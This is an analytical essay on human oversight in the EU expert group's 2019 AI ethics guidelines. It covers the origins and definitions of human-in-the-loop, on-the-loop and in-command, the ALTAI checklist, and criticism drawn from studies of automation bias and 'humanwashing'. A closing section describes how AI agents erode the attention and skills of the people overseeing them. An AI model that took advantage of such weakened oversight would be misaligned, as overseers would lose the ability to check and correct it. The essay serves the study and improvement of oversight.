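# Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command: human oversight in the EU expert group's AI ethics guidelines

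## The EU expert group and the origin of its oversight terms

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. On 8 April 2019, an independent expert group that the European Commission had appointed in 2018 published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The first of its seven requirements is human agency and oversight, for which the experts named three forms of oversight: human-in-the-loop, where a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system; human-on-the-loop, where people can intervene during design and then monitor the system in operation; and human-in-command, where people oversee the system's overall activity and effects and decide when and how to use it.

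All three terms were in use before 2019. "Human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" had come out of engineering and military debate over several decades. "Human-in-command", which an EU advisory committee had promoted in 2017, was much newer and closer to a political slogan.

### The group and its guidelines

In April 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, presented an AI strategy to increase investment, prepare for social and economic change, and establish an ethical and legal framework. That June it set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (the expert group) to help with the framework, choosing 52 members from nearly 500 applications (Rugani, 2023, *Potentialities and Margins for Improvement of the European AI Alliance*).

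The group had to write ethics guidelines for the people who build and use AI systems, and separate policy and investment recommendations for governments and EU institutions. Many bodies had already issued ethical principles for AI by then. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group's work at the Commission, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission wanted something more usable, with steps that a developer could take.

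The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the group's 52 members, was more critical. In slides for an event at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers in the whole group. He described the guidelines as "strongly industry-dominated" and complained that the non-negotiable "red lines" had gone. He also warned of "ethics-washing", meaning ethical debate that serves to delay or replace regulation, and called for binding rules. He still rated the guidelines as much better than anything China or the United States had.

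The group had no power to write binding rules. The guidelines are voluntary and are not an official position of the Commission. The Commission welcomed them the same day in a policy paper, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which gave them political backing but no legal force. Ignoring them does not in itself break any law. The EU's AI Act, which is binding, came five years later. Rugani notes that when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it traced the requirements for high-risk systems back to the guidelines.

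The guidelines start from four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system works and why it produced a given decision). The group used these to derive its seven requirements, which concern human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, diversity and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. An assessment list turns the requirements into questions an organisation can ask about its own system. More than 350 stakeholders took part in piloting the 2019 version of the list, and the group issued the final version in July 2020.

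### Where the terms came from

The "loop" in these terms comes from control engineering, where a device measures something, compares the result with a target, makes a correction and measures again, as a thermostat does with room temperature. A pilot who holds an altitude by hand is part of such a loop, reading the altimeter and making each correction, until an autopilot takes over both tasks.

After the Second World War, researchers in American aviation began to ask systematically which jobs to leave to people. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues drew up two lists, judging people better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgment, and machines better at working fast, applying force, repeating tasks and doing many things at once. Designers could use the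 lists to divide up tasks, but each task went either to the person or to the machine.

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked on remotely operated undersea vehicles, published a finer scale in 1978. It had ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. At one of the middle levels the computer chooses an action and carries it out only if a person approves. One level up, it carries the action out unless a person steps in to stop it. That single step is roughly what people later meant by the difference between "in" and "on" the loop. (Whether people are any good at watching a machine and stepping in on time is another matter, and critics of the guidelines took it up.)

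In a 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, the US Air Force expected people to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It sorts robotic weapons by the human's role, which gave campaigners a way to judge how close a weapon came to what they wanted to ban. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon can do both by itself, but an operator watches and can override it. An out-of-the-loop weapon acts without human input.

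The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), the first version of the guidelines, contains a section on lethal autonomous weapons, in which the group supported a European Parliament resolution on the subject from September 2018. The section is about "meaningful human control" over selecting and attacking targets, and the words "in the loop" and "on the loop" do not appear, so the draft does not prove that the group took its vocabulary directly from the weapons debate. The group also changed the military meaning of "on the loop". An operator on the loop of a weapon must be able to stop it while it is running, whereas the group's definition places the intervention in the design cycle and leaves monitoring for afterwards.

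The origin of "human-in-command" is better documented. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) is an advisory body in which employers, trade unions and other civil society organisations comment on EU policy. On 31 May 2017 it adopted an opinion on AI's consequences for the market, production, consumption, employment and society. The EESC's record of the opinion, *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), classes it as own-initiative, meaning that no other EU institution had asked for it. Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of the committee's Workers' Group, was the rapporteur, responsible for drafting the opinion.

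Muller explained the phrase in an EESC press release, *Artificial Intelligence*. Part of the idea was that machines stay machines and people keep control of them at all times. Beyond this technical control, people should also decide "if, when and how" AI enters everyday life, including whether they want it to do certain jobs, give care or make medical decisions. A stop button cannot settle that choice, which comes before anyone switches a system on. In Muller's telling, the choice belongs to society as much as to the operator. The origin in the Workers' Group also shows in the press release's strong focus on jobs and on workers keeping "autonomy and pleasure in their work".

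A year later the phrase had a somewhat different meaning. Solal (2018), in *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, reported two ideas that Muller wanted to see in EU texts. One was that a human should make high-risk decisions, perhaps with a machine's help. The other was that a human must be able to explain the reasons for a machine's decision, which required a human "in command". Explaining one decision is a narrower task than deciding whether to use AI at all, so the term evidently still had no fixed meaning. Muller also told the news agency that the Commission had taken up the suggestions "almost 100%", though this is an advocate's own estimate. The Commission set up the expert group that month, and the draft lists Muller as a member, with the EESC as one of two affiliations.

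### From ten requirements to seven

The draft of 18 December 2018 listed ten requirements alphabetically so that none would look more important than another. Oversight and autonomy were separate requirements, numbered four and six. The table matches the draft's requirements with the final ones by subject.

| Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|
| Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight); Respect for (& Enhancement of) Human Autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
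| Robustness; Safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| Respect for Privacy; Data Governance | Privacy and data governance |
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Design for all; Non-Discrimination | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| (no separate requirement) | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Accountability | Accountability |

The draft's oversight requirement starts with an AI system's autonomy, which a footnote divides into five levels, from programs that only respond to a stimulus to machines that would have to understand the rules and conventions of the world around them. The group wrote that systems with more autonomy need more testing and stricter governance. It also called for earlier or more human intervention when a system has a larger effect on society, and said that people who use an AI system at work should be free to depart from its recommendations.

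The requirement on human autonomy dealt with how AI products affect the people who use them. The group was mainly concerned about manipulative "nudging" by highly personalised services. It thought a system meant to help a user should support the preferences that the user has set.

The draft uses none of the three names for oversight, although it includes some of the ideas behind them. Under robustness, the group described a fall-back plan in which the system requests a human operator before it continues, which fairly describes human-in-the-loop oversight. The draft's checklist also includes questions about human control "in each stage" and about a "stop button".

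The final text merged the draft's two requirements into one and introduced the terms human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. The phrase "human agency" was already in the draft, as a subtitle for its principle of autonomy. The draft tied stricter testing to greater autonomy in the machine, while the final text ties it to "the less oversight a human can exercise". The results may often be the same, but under the final wording two systems with equal autonomy can call for different amounts of testing if people can supervise one of them and not the other.

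The public consultation is the obvious place to look for the reason. It closed on 1 February 2019 with 506 contributions, by Rugani's count, and representatives of the member states had commented at a meeting on 22 January. According to the timetable in Metzinger's slides, the group was to discuss the chapter with the requirements on 14 February and settle the last open points on 18 and 19 March, which left less than seven weeks for the revision.

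Some respondents did ask for firmer human control. In its *Stakeholders' Consultation on Draft AI Ethics Guidelines*, the European Humanist Federation demanded that human intervention remain "possible at all times", and CEC (2019), which represents managers, wanted a human evaluator and decision maker "at all critical moments at least". The federation was commenting on the principle of autonomy, where it thought human control over AI decisions belonged, a view at least in the spirit of the merger. But in making these demands, neither organisation named the three modes or proposed joining the two requirements.

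Rugani lists changes that followed the consultation, such as the new requirement on society and the environment and the removal of the principle "do good", but mentions neither the merger nor the modes. The sharpest disagreement Smuha reports was over whether to include worries about artificial general intelligence and machines as moral agents. According to Smuha, the group also released a summary of the feedback, with its responses, on the same day as the final text. Unless that summary contains an explanation, the reason for the change is not documented.

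The group merged requirements throughout the list, as the table shows, so it may have combined oversight with autonomy simply for tidiness. "Human-in-command" most likely came through Muller, who was a member of the group. The final definition includes the power to decide when and how to use a system, or not to use it at all, which is close to Muller's "if, when and how". This is an inference from the group's membership, and it does not explain why the group set the phrase beside two engineering terms as though all three were answers to the same question.

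### The existing rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already had a rule about keeping people involved in automated decisions when the group began its work. The rule, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human intervention.

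As an exception, an organisation may decide by machine alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the cases of contract and consent, the person can still insist on human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

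Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a bank employee turns down a loan after looking at a computer's score, it can be argued that a human made the decision and that Article 22 does not apply. In guidance finalised in February 2018, Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent the use of a token human to avoid the article. Under the guidance, whoever reviews the decision must have the authority and competence to change it. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender who receives the score draws strongly on it.

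The expert group cited Article 22 under human agency, as a right that people already have, and not under oversight. This placement makes sense because Article 22 is for the person affected by a decision, who can invoke it against that decision. The three modes of oversight are for the organisation that builds or runs the system, and they can apply where there is no personal data, as with a machine that controls a chemical plant. The principle of autonomy in the group's draft had given individuals broader rights. It included rights to decide whether to be subject to "direct or indirect AI decision making", to opt out and to withdraw, and it was not limited to decisions that were fully automated or had serious effects. Rugani records that the group aligned the final text's terminology with the GDPR. Under human agency, the final text relied on the narrower right that was already law.

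## What the guidelines mean by human agency and the three kinds of oversight

The requirement on human agency and oversight fills about a page of the guidelines, in section 1.1 of their second chapter. The group derived it from the principle of respect for human autonomy and divided it into parts on fundamental rights, human agency and human oversight.

### Fundamental rights and human agency

An AI system can help people exercise their rights, for instance by making education easier to reach, but it can also damage those rights. Where there is such a risk, the group wants organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before developing the system, when they can still decide not to build it. The assessment should establish whether the organisation can reduce the risks, or whether respect for other people's rights and freedoms justifies them in a democratic society. European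 courts use a similar test for laws that restrict privacy or free expression. The group also wants organisations to have a way to receive outside feedback on any system that may infringe rights.

In the guidelines, human agency means that users can make informed, autonomous decisions about AI systems. They need the knowledge and tools to understand a system and interact with it "to a satisfactory degree" and, where possible, to challenge it. The system should help them make better choices in line with their own goals. The expert group was worried about systems that use manipulation, deception, herding or conditioning to influence people in ways they can hardly notice.

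The word "users" is somewhat ambiguous here. At a bank, the user of a credit model could be the employee who reads the score or the customer who applied for the loan. The group wrote of automated decisions with legal effects "on users", but the GDPR right it had in mind protects the person the decision is about, who may never use the system.

### The three definitions

The group wrote that oversight is meant to keep an AI system from undermining human autonomy or causing other harm. It said organisations "may" achieve this through mechanisms "such as" the three modes, so all three are optional and other mechanisms are possible. None of the definitions specifies who the human is, so it could be an operator, a manager or an engineer. The table gives further details.

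| Mode | When people act | What they act on | Power in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | In every decision cycle | A single decision | To intervene |
| Human-on-the-loop | During the design cycle, then while the system runs | The design, then the system's operation | To intervene in the design and to monitor the operation |
| Human-in-command | Before and during use | The system's overall activity, its wider effects and its use in a particular situation | To decide when and how to use the system, if at all; to set how much discretion people have; to make sure that someone can override a decision |

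The guidelines define human-in-the-loop as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". This requires only that a person be able to intervene, not that they do, so it could cover both a system that waits for approval and one that acts unless someone stops it. In the weapons debate, only the system that waits for approval would count as in the loop.

In the same sentence, the group added that such intervention is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". It gave no examples, but a car that brakes for a pedestrian cannot wait for the driver's consent, and drivers would not want to be consulted about everything else the car does. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), a case study of a driver-assistance system called SMIRK, says that the driver deals with the car as a whole and should not have to handle separate messages from tens of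 subsystems. The group's remark is realistic, but the group gave no test for identifying the cases it covers. An organisation that wants to avoid the cost of human-in-the-loop oversight can therefore quote the remark without showing that it applies to its own system.

The guidelines define human-on-the-loop as human intervention "during the design cycle of the system" and "monitoring the system's operation". On the most natural reading, people can change the system while designing it and watch it once it runs. The definition does not expressly give them any power over the running system. An operator who sees the system going wrong may well have such power, but it has to come from something other than this definition.

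Later papers reword the sentence in different ways, usually without noting the change. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* changes the "and" to "or", so that a person who only monitors would be enough. *Stakeholder-specific adoption of AI in HRM*, a study of AI in personnel management, lets people intervene during monitoring as well as development, adding a power missing from the original. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), which cites the guidelines, also lets people intervene in critical decisions, but it reserves the mode for low-risk systems, a limit the group did not set.

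The group's wording can be read more charitably if the "loop" covers a system's entire life, from development through deployment and beyond, as it does in *Let Me Take Over*. People then release a system, monitor it, find a fault and correct the next version, so monitoring does lead to intervention, but later. That may be good enough for a film recommender, but it is not much use to someone whose claim for housing support a system has just refused.

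Human-in-command is the broadest of the three kinds of oversight. It covers overseeing a system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, which is work for a board or a ministry. It also covers deciding when and how to use the system "in any particular situation", including whether to use it at all, and being able to override a single decision. The draft included a freedom to depart from a system's recommendations at work. In the final text, whoever is in command can arrange that freedom by setting "levels of human discretion", so an employee may have as much of it as a manager chooses to grant.

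Human-in-command seems to be the level at which an organisation chooses between the other two modes, since the person in command can arrange for others to override decisions. It is easily mistaken for a stricter version of human-in-the-loop. *Stakeholder-specific adoption of AI in HRM* ranks the three modes as low, medium and high oversight, with human-in-the-loop lowest. The experts consulted for the paper preferred human-in-command, but one explained that a human should always be able to overrule the system "in every step", which fairly describes human-in-the-loop.

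### Less oversight, more testing

The group ended the passage with the rule that had replaced the draft's link between autonomy and testing. The rule is that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. This version fits better with the remark about human-in-the-loop, because it sets out what an organisation should do when nobody can intervene in every decision. For example, the maker of an automatic brake can test it in thousands of situations before selling it.

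The group attached no amounts to this rule, which applies only "other things being equal". It compares systems with similar stakes, or two ways of running the same system. The group also wrote that the degree of oversight can depend on the area of application and the potential risk. A music recommender that nobody supervises may therefore need less testing than a closely supervised medical system.

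The rule also refers to the oversight that a human *can* exercise. Suppose an employer gives its staff an override button but so much work that they never have time to use it. Formally, the staff can exercise a lot of oversight, so the employer could argue for lighter testing. This would defeat the rule's purpose, but a literal reading allows it.

Shortly before the rule, the guidelines state that "public enforcers", meaning authorities such as data protection regulators, must be able to exercise oversight in line with their mandate. This is the only "must" in the passage on oversight, and the group did not say whether companies or lawmakers have to ensure this. The guidelines are voluntary, so the word creates no legal duty, and the authorities' powers come from other laws. For an organisation, this presumably means keeping records an inspector can use.

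### An invented example: a benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a month. A model scores each claim by how likely the claimant is to qualify, and the agency uses the score to approve or refuse the claim. A caseworker needs five minutes to check one claim properly.

Human-in-the-loop oversight requires that a caseworker be able to intervene in every decision. If the agency takes this to mean checking every claim, the checks will take 50,000 minutes a month, or about 833 hours, which is full-time work for six people at roughly 140 hours each. With only two people, the agency would have to check each claim in under two minutes, and the checks would start to lose their value. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, one that turns into rubber-stamping as the volume grows.

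Under human-on-the-loop oversight, caseworkers would help the engineers design the model, for example by choosing test cases and deciding what score should lead to a refusal. After the launch, a caseworker would check a random 2% sample of claims, which is 200 claims and would take about 17 hours.

A sample of this size is good at finding common faults. If the model gets 3% of claims wrong, it makes 300 mistakes a month, and about six of them should appear in the sample. Rare faults are harder to catch. Each claim has a 98% chance of being left out, so the sample has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of missing a fault that affects 20 claimants in a month. And when the sample does reveal a fault, most of the people harmed by the fault are outside the sample, so the agency still has to find them.

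Suppose the caseworker notices that the model is refusing self-employed people who qualify. The caseworker reports this, and the engineers take a month to correct the model. The definition of human-on-the-loop does not give the caseworker or the engineers the power to stop the refusals in the meantime.

The agency's managers can do so if they are in command. They could stop using the model for self-employed claimants the same day and send those claims to caseworkers. Before the launch, they would have decided whether to use a model at all, whether it could refuse claims or only approve them, and how freely caseworkers could depart from its scores. They would also watch for wider effects, such as eligible people no longer applying because they expect a machine to turn them down.

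The agency can combine modes. It could let the model approve claims by itself but have a caseworker check every proposed refusal before it goes out. If the model proposes 1,200 refusals a month, checking them takes 100 hours. Checking a 2% sample of the other 8,800 claims takes about 15 more. The total is about 115 hours, compared with 833 for checking every claim. Under the balancing rule, the agency should then test the model's approvals more thoroughly than its refusals, because people will check only 2% of the approvals.

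*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends much the same layers of oversight, with individual approval for cases that exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable groups. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the EDPS, the EU institutions' data protection supervisor, also sees a role for human judgment in design, live monitoring and later audits.

### From the 2019 assessment list to ALTAI

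The assessment list at the end of the guidelines, around page 27, includes questions on oversight that are more concrete than the definitions and do not name the three modes. The group asked organisations whether they had considered the right level of human control for the system and its use, and whether they could describe it. Organisations also had to state who the "human in control" was, and when and with what tools that person could intervene. Other questions covered audits and, for self-learning or autonomous systems, ways to detect that something could go wrong and respond.

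The group also asked about a "stop button" or another procedure for safely aborting an operation, and whether this would abort the whole process, abort part of it or hand control to a human. At the benefits agency, halting everything would delay decisions on 10,000 claims a month, while handing control to people would require staff the agency may not have. The group's questions cover much of what the definitions leave open, including who acts and whether anyone can interrupt a system in operation.

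From June 2019 the group tested the list through an online survey, in-depth interviews with organisations and comments on the European AI Alliance, the Commission's discussion forum. The High-Level Expert Group on AI reports in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the feedback led to a shorter list with fewer overlaps, fewer adjectives open to interpretation and a clearer line between legal obligations and recommendations. The group presented this version, ALTAI, on 17 July 2020.

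The guidelines place the fundamental rights impact assessment before development, but the *Fundamental Rights* part of ALTAI now makes it a separate step before the self-assessment. This matters because an organisation can also use ALTAI for a system it has bought or already runs, when it is too late to decide against building it.

ALTAI has five questions on human oversight. The first lists the three modes among its options, and organisations can tick as many as apply, so a self-learning system can have one human on the loop and another in command. Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) instead summarises the question as a choice between a self-learning or autonomous system and one under human oversight in one of the three modes. The second question, on whether the people overseeing the system have had specific training for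 this, is new and useful. The remaining three cover detecting harmful effects, the stop button and special measures for self-learning or autonomous systems.

The shorter list omits the question about who the "human in control" is and when and how that person can intervene. The benefits agency could therefore tick "human-on-the-loop" without naming the caseworker who checks the sample or explaining what happens to the results. Some of ALTAI's other questions on human agency suit only certain products. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* found that several did not apply to SMIRK, because it mostly exchanges information with other parts of the car, and recommended moving questions about direct contact with people to a separate subsection.

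ALTAI keeps the question about a stop button, as the sample questions in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* show, but drops the follow-up about what the button does. An organisation with a button can therefore answer yes whether pressing it passes the work to trained staff or leaves the work undone. The AI Act, which later included a stop button too, includes more detail on how the system should halt, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the Act does not specify who may order a halt.

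## Criticism of the three kinds of oversight as vague, and the replies

Critics complain that the three kinds of oversight have no clear boundaries, that the guidelines leave out what an overseer needs, and that people are often bad at overseeing machines. Some of these critics wrote about the guidelines, while others wrote about human oversight in general, though their arguments also apply to the 2019 text.

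### Gates and switches

People use the loop terms differently. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, note that "human-in-the-loop" can refer to an annotator who labels examples for a learning system or to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Larsson (2021), in *AI in the EU*, applies the term to playlist recommendations that depend on listeners' continuing input, although skipping a song is hardly oversight. Even readers of the guidelines disagree about how to rank the three modes. The legal scholar Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, treats them as degrees of oversight, from step-by-step monitoring by a human in the loop to overall monitoring by a human in command. This is the reverse of the ranking in the study of personnel management.

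Baum and Laux propose classifying oversight by what would happen if the person did nothing, rather than by where the person stands in relation to a loop. If there would be no decision, the person is in the loop and works like a gate. If there would still be a decision, but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is on the loop and works like a switch. A compulsory signature is a gate, even if signing has become routine, while a right of veto that lapses after an hour is a switch.

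A person on the loop can act at different times. Synchronous control is the only kind that lets the person step in and change an individual decision before it takes effect, whether they have seconds or days to do so. In asynchronous control, the person reviews past decisions, perhaps in a weekly audit, and changes how the system behaves in future. In anticipatory control, the person sets limits in advance, such as how sensitive an automatic brake should be.

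Baum and Laux do not discuss the guidelines by name, but their scheme is easy to apply to the invented benefits agency.

| Arrangement at the agency | Baum and Laux | The guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal goes out until a caseworker signs it | In the loop | Human-in-the-loop |
| Each refusal takes effect after a week unless a caseworker stops it | On the loop, synchronous | Human-in-the-loop |
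| A caseworker checks a monthly sample, and engineers then correct the model | On the loop, asynchronous | Human-on-the-loop, on a charitable reading |
| Caseworkers help to design the model, then watch its results without power to change anything | Neither | Human-on-the-loop, read literally |
| Managers bar the model from refusing self-employed people and review the ban every month | On the loop, anticipatory | Human-in-command |
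| Managers decide against using a model | Outside the scheme, which covers systems in operation | Human-in-command |

The second row is the awkward one for the expert group, because the group's definition of human-in-the-loop includes a person whom Baum and Laux, like participants in the weapons debate, would place on the loop.

In the guidelines' version of human-on-the-loop, people help with the design, but that does not necessarily make any of them a switch. Baum and Laux treat a choice that nobody can revisit as part of design. They count early choices as anticipatory control only if people make them for a particular use of a live system and can revise them after seeing how it behaves.

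In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would drop the loop metaphor for decision systems. In a robot, information travels from the sensors to a controller and instructions travel back to the motors, forming a loop that a person can join. A loan decision, however, does not normally go back to the many places its data came from. The metaphor is also confusing because, in everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means giving them information, usually without expecting them to do anything about it.

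In the group's defence, it offered the modes as examples, and choosing one label over another had no legal consequence. Sharper definitions would still leave room for judgment. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route, but cannot intervene once the emergency brake acts. The right label therefore depends on the process. A gate also does not guarantee oversight, because an employee in the loop can click "approve" on everything.

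This is a fair answer to anyone who wants perfect categories, but the ambiguity causes a practical problem. The group's remark that human-in-the-loop intervention is often neither possible nor desirable holds for many gates but far fewer switches. Even if the benefits agency lacks the staff to sign off every claim, it could delay every refusal for a week and let a caseworker stop the doubtful ones. Because the guidelines use one term for both arrangements, an organisation can reject a less demanding switch with an argument that only works against a gate.

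### What an overseer needs

Koulu examined the guidelines together with the Commission's 2018 strategy and its 2019 policy paper, working backwards from the proposed solution, human control, to the problem it implies. Koulu's main complaint is that none of the three documents gives criteria for when an overseer should intervene, or discusses what expertise the job takes and whether people can do it.

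This is slightly harsh on the guidelines. Koulu acknowledges the assessment list's questions about the overseer, and the expert group later added one on training. But each organisation answers these questions for itself, and none of the possible answers counts as a failure.

Koulu also thinks that policymakers ignored decades of research. The best-known work is "Ironies of Automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published in 1983. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job partly to remove unreliable humans, but then leave those humans the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, people must watch the machine and take over when it fails. They do both badly, and automating the easy parts of the job makes the remaining parts harder.

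In a further irony, an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The operator cannot follow the computer's reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The EDPS's TechDispatch paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) quotes Bainbridge's conclusion that the human monitor has "an impossible task". Bainbridge still expected people to keep a substantial role, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them.

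That last reason is close to Koulu's suspicion about EU policy, which is that the human may be in the loop to make automated decisions seem legitimate, whether or not that person can control the system. On this reading, the promise of human control helps to justify more automation.

The human can also end up with the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studied accidents involving automated systems, calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person who had little control over an automated system absorbs the responsibility for its failure. Elish's cases, as Koulu recounts them, include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Investigators attributed both to human error, although system design and the interaction between people and machines had contributed.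 Aviation certification standards add to the problem because they recognise only mechanical failure as a machine fault, so the pilot gets the blame when pilot and automation share control and nothing has physically broken.

A caseworker with an override button and two minutes for each claim would be in a similar position. When a wrongful refusal came to light, the agency could say that a human had been able to stop it.

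It would not have taken much to describe what an overseer needs. The EDPS adopts four conditions from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues:

- a means of intervening in the system and overriding it
- the information needed to judge its decisions
- the authority to depart from them
- intentions that fit the role, such as wanting the decisions to be fair

The guidelines deal with the first condition, and their separate requirement on transparency helps with the second. Human-in-command touches on the third, since whoever is in command can decide how much discretion others have. The fourth is missing, and Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, shows why it matters. The system compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and produced debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and had the power to stop wrong ones, but management set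 targets for the number of notices, which gave staff good reason not to use that power. Many employees sent notices out without a proper review.

Koulu's criticism is weak in assuming that an overseer is mainly an operator, because human-in-command is largely a job for managers. Managers do not have to spot a fault within seconds, so Bainbridge's ironies affect them less. They can also give an overseer more time or training. The group could therefore naturally have set out the missing conditions under human-in-command, but it did not.

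Koulu also concedes that human involvement may have value apart from catching errors, because the law has traditionally tied a decision's justification to the human who made it. Someone who loses their housing support may reasonably want a person to answer for it. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it offers little comfort if the person who answers for the decision cannot change it.

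### How well people oversee

Even an overseer with time and authority may do the job badly. The EDPS lists twelve flawed assumptions about human oversight of automated decisions. Two are about technology, namely that a system will stay within the conditions its designers expected and that it will hand unusual cases to a human. Three are about behaviour, namely that operators know what to do, are able to do it, and have the right intentions. The other seven are about how people and systems interact, and include the beliefs that automation does not influence human judgment, that operators have the authority and tools to override a system, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a system's defects.

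One of the EDPS's examples is Poland's employment service, where from 2014 to 2019 an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. On paper, this met the guidelines' definition of human-in-the-loop oversight, since an adviser could intervene in every case.

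Experiments show that even trained professionals follow bad advice. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong recommendations for antidepressants led to worse treatment choices when they came with simple explanations. Giving an overseer more information may therefore not be enough.

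The Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment, on discrimination, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game that measured whether they repaid a loan. They used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models used neither characteristic.

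In the summer of 2023, professionals from personnel departments and banks then chose whom to hire or lend to, with each person choosing from 12 pairs of applicants. Of the 1,411 participants, 460 worked without AI, 474 with a fair model and 477 with a generic one. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with a generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

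The warning made no visible difference, as participants were no more likely to follow the fair models than the discriminatory ones. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the models would have earned most of them more money. The advice still affected their choices. Without AI, participants tended to favour women. With a fair model this preference disappeared, and with a generic model it became a preference for men. The fair models did not remove bias over nationality.

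Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, an over-reliance on it. The radiologists showed automation bias. Telling overseers to be more sceptical might therefore help in a hospital but do harm in a personnel department, at least when the model is fairer than the person using it.

The experiment was somewhat artificial, since the profiles were bare and participants earned only about €4 to €6 on average. But it tested a strong form of human involvement, because every participant was a gate in Baum and Laux's sense and no applicant could succeed without a human choice. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, which Koulu had found missing. In the EU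 Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own researchers concluded that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

Wilson and colleagues cite a review in which Vaccaro and colleagues examined more than a hundred studies and found that humans and AI together performed significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, while there were gains in tasks that involved creating something. Combining the two also tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than the human, so a better model can make the human check less useful.

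Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing" when people mention a human in the loop to make a system look safe without evidence that the human has any effect. They also see a legal incentive for companies to claim human involvement, because the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal. The paper is a polemic and does not measure how common humanwashing is, but its advice to ask what the human changes, and what evidence there is for it, is sensible.

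The newest difficulty comes from AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks with little human direction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents weakens the skills that oversight requires. Agents repeatedly ask for permission to continue, and users stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. People who delegate the work also gradually lose the knowledge needed to check it. Much of the evidence is early or comes from users' own reports, but the mechanism is the one Bainbridge described. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses, and employers to rotate overseers and keep their skills in use.

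Agents also make the guidelines' definition of human-in-the-loop harder to apply. An agent may edit a hundred files to complete one task, and the group did not say whether that is one "decision cycle" or a hundred.

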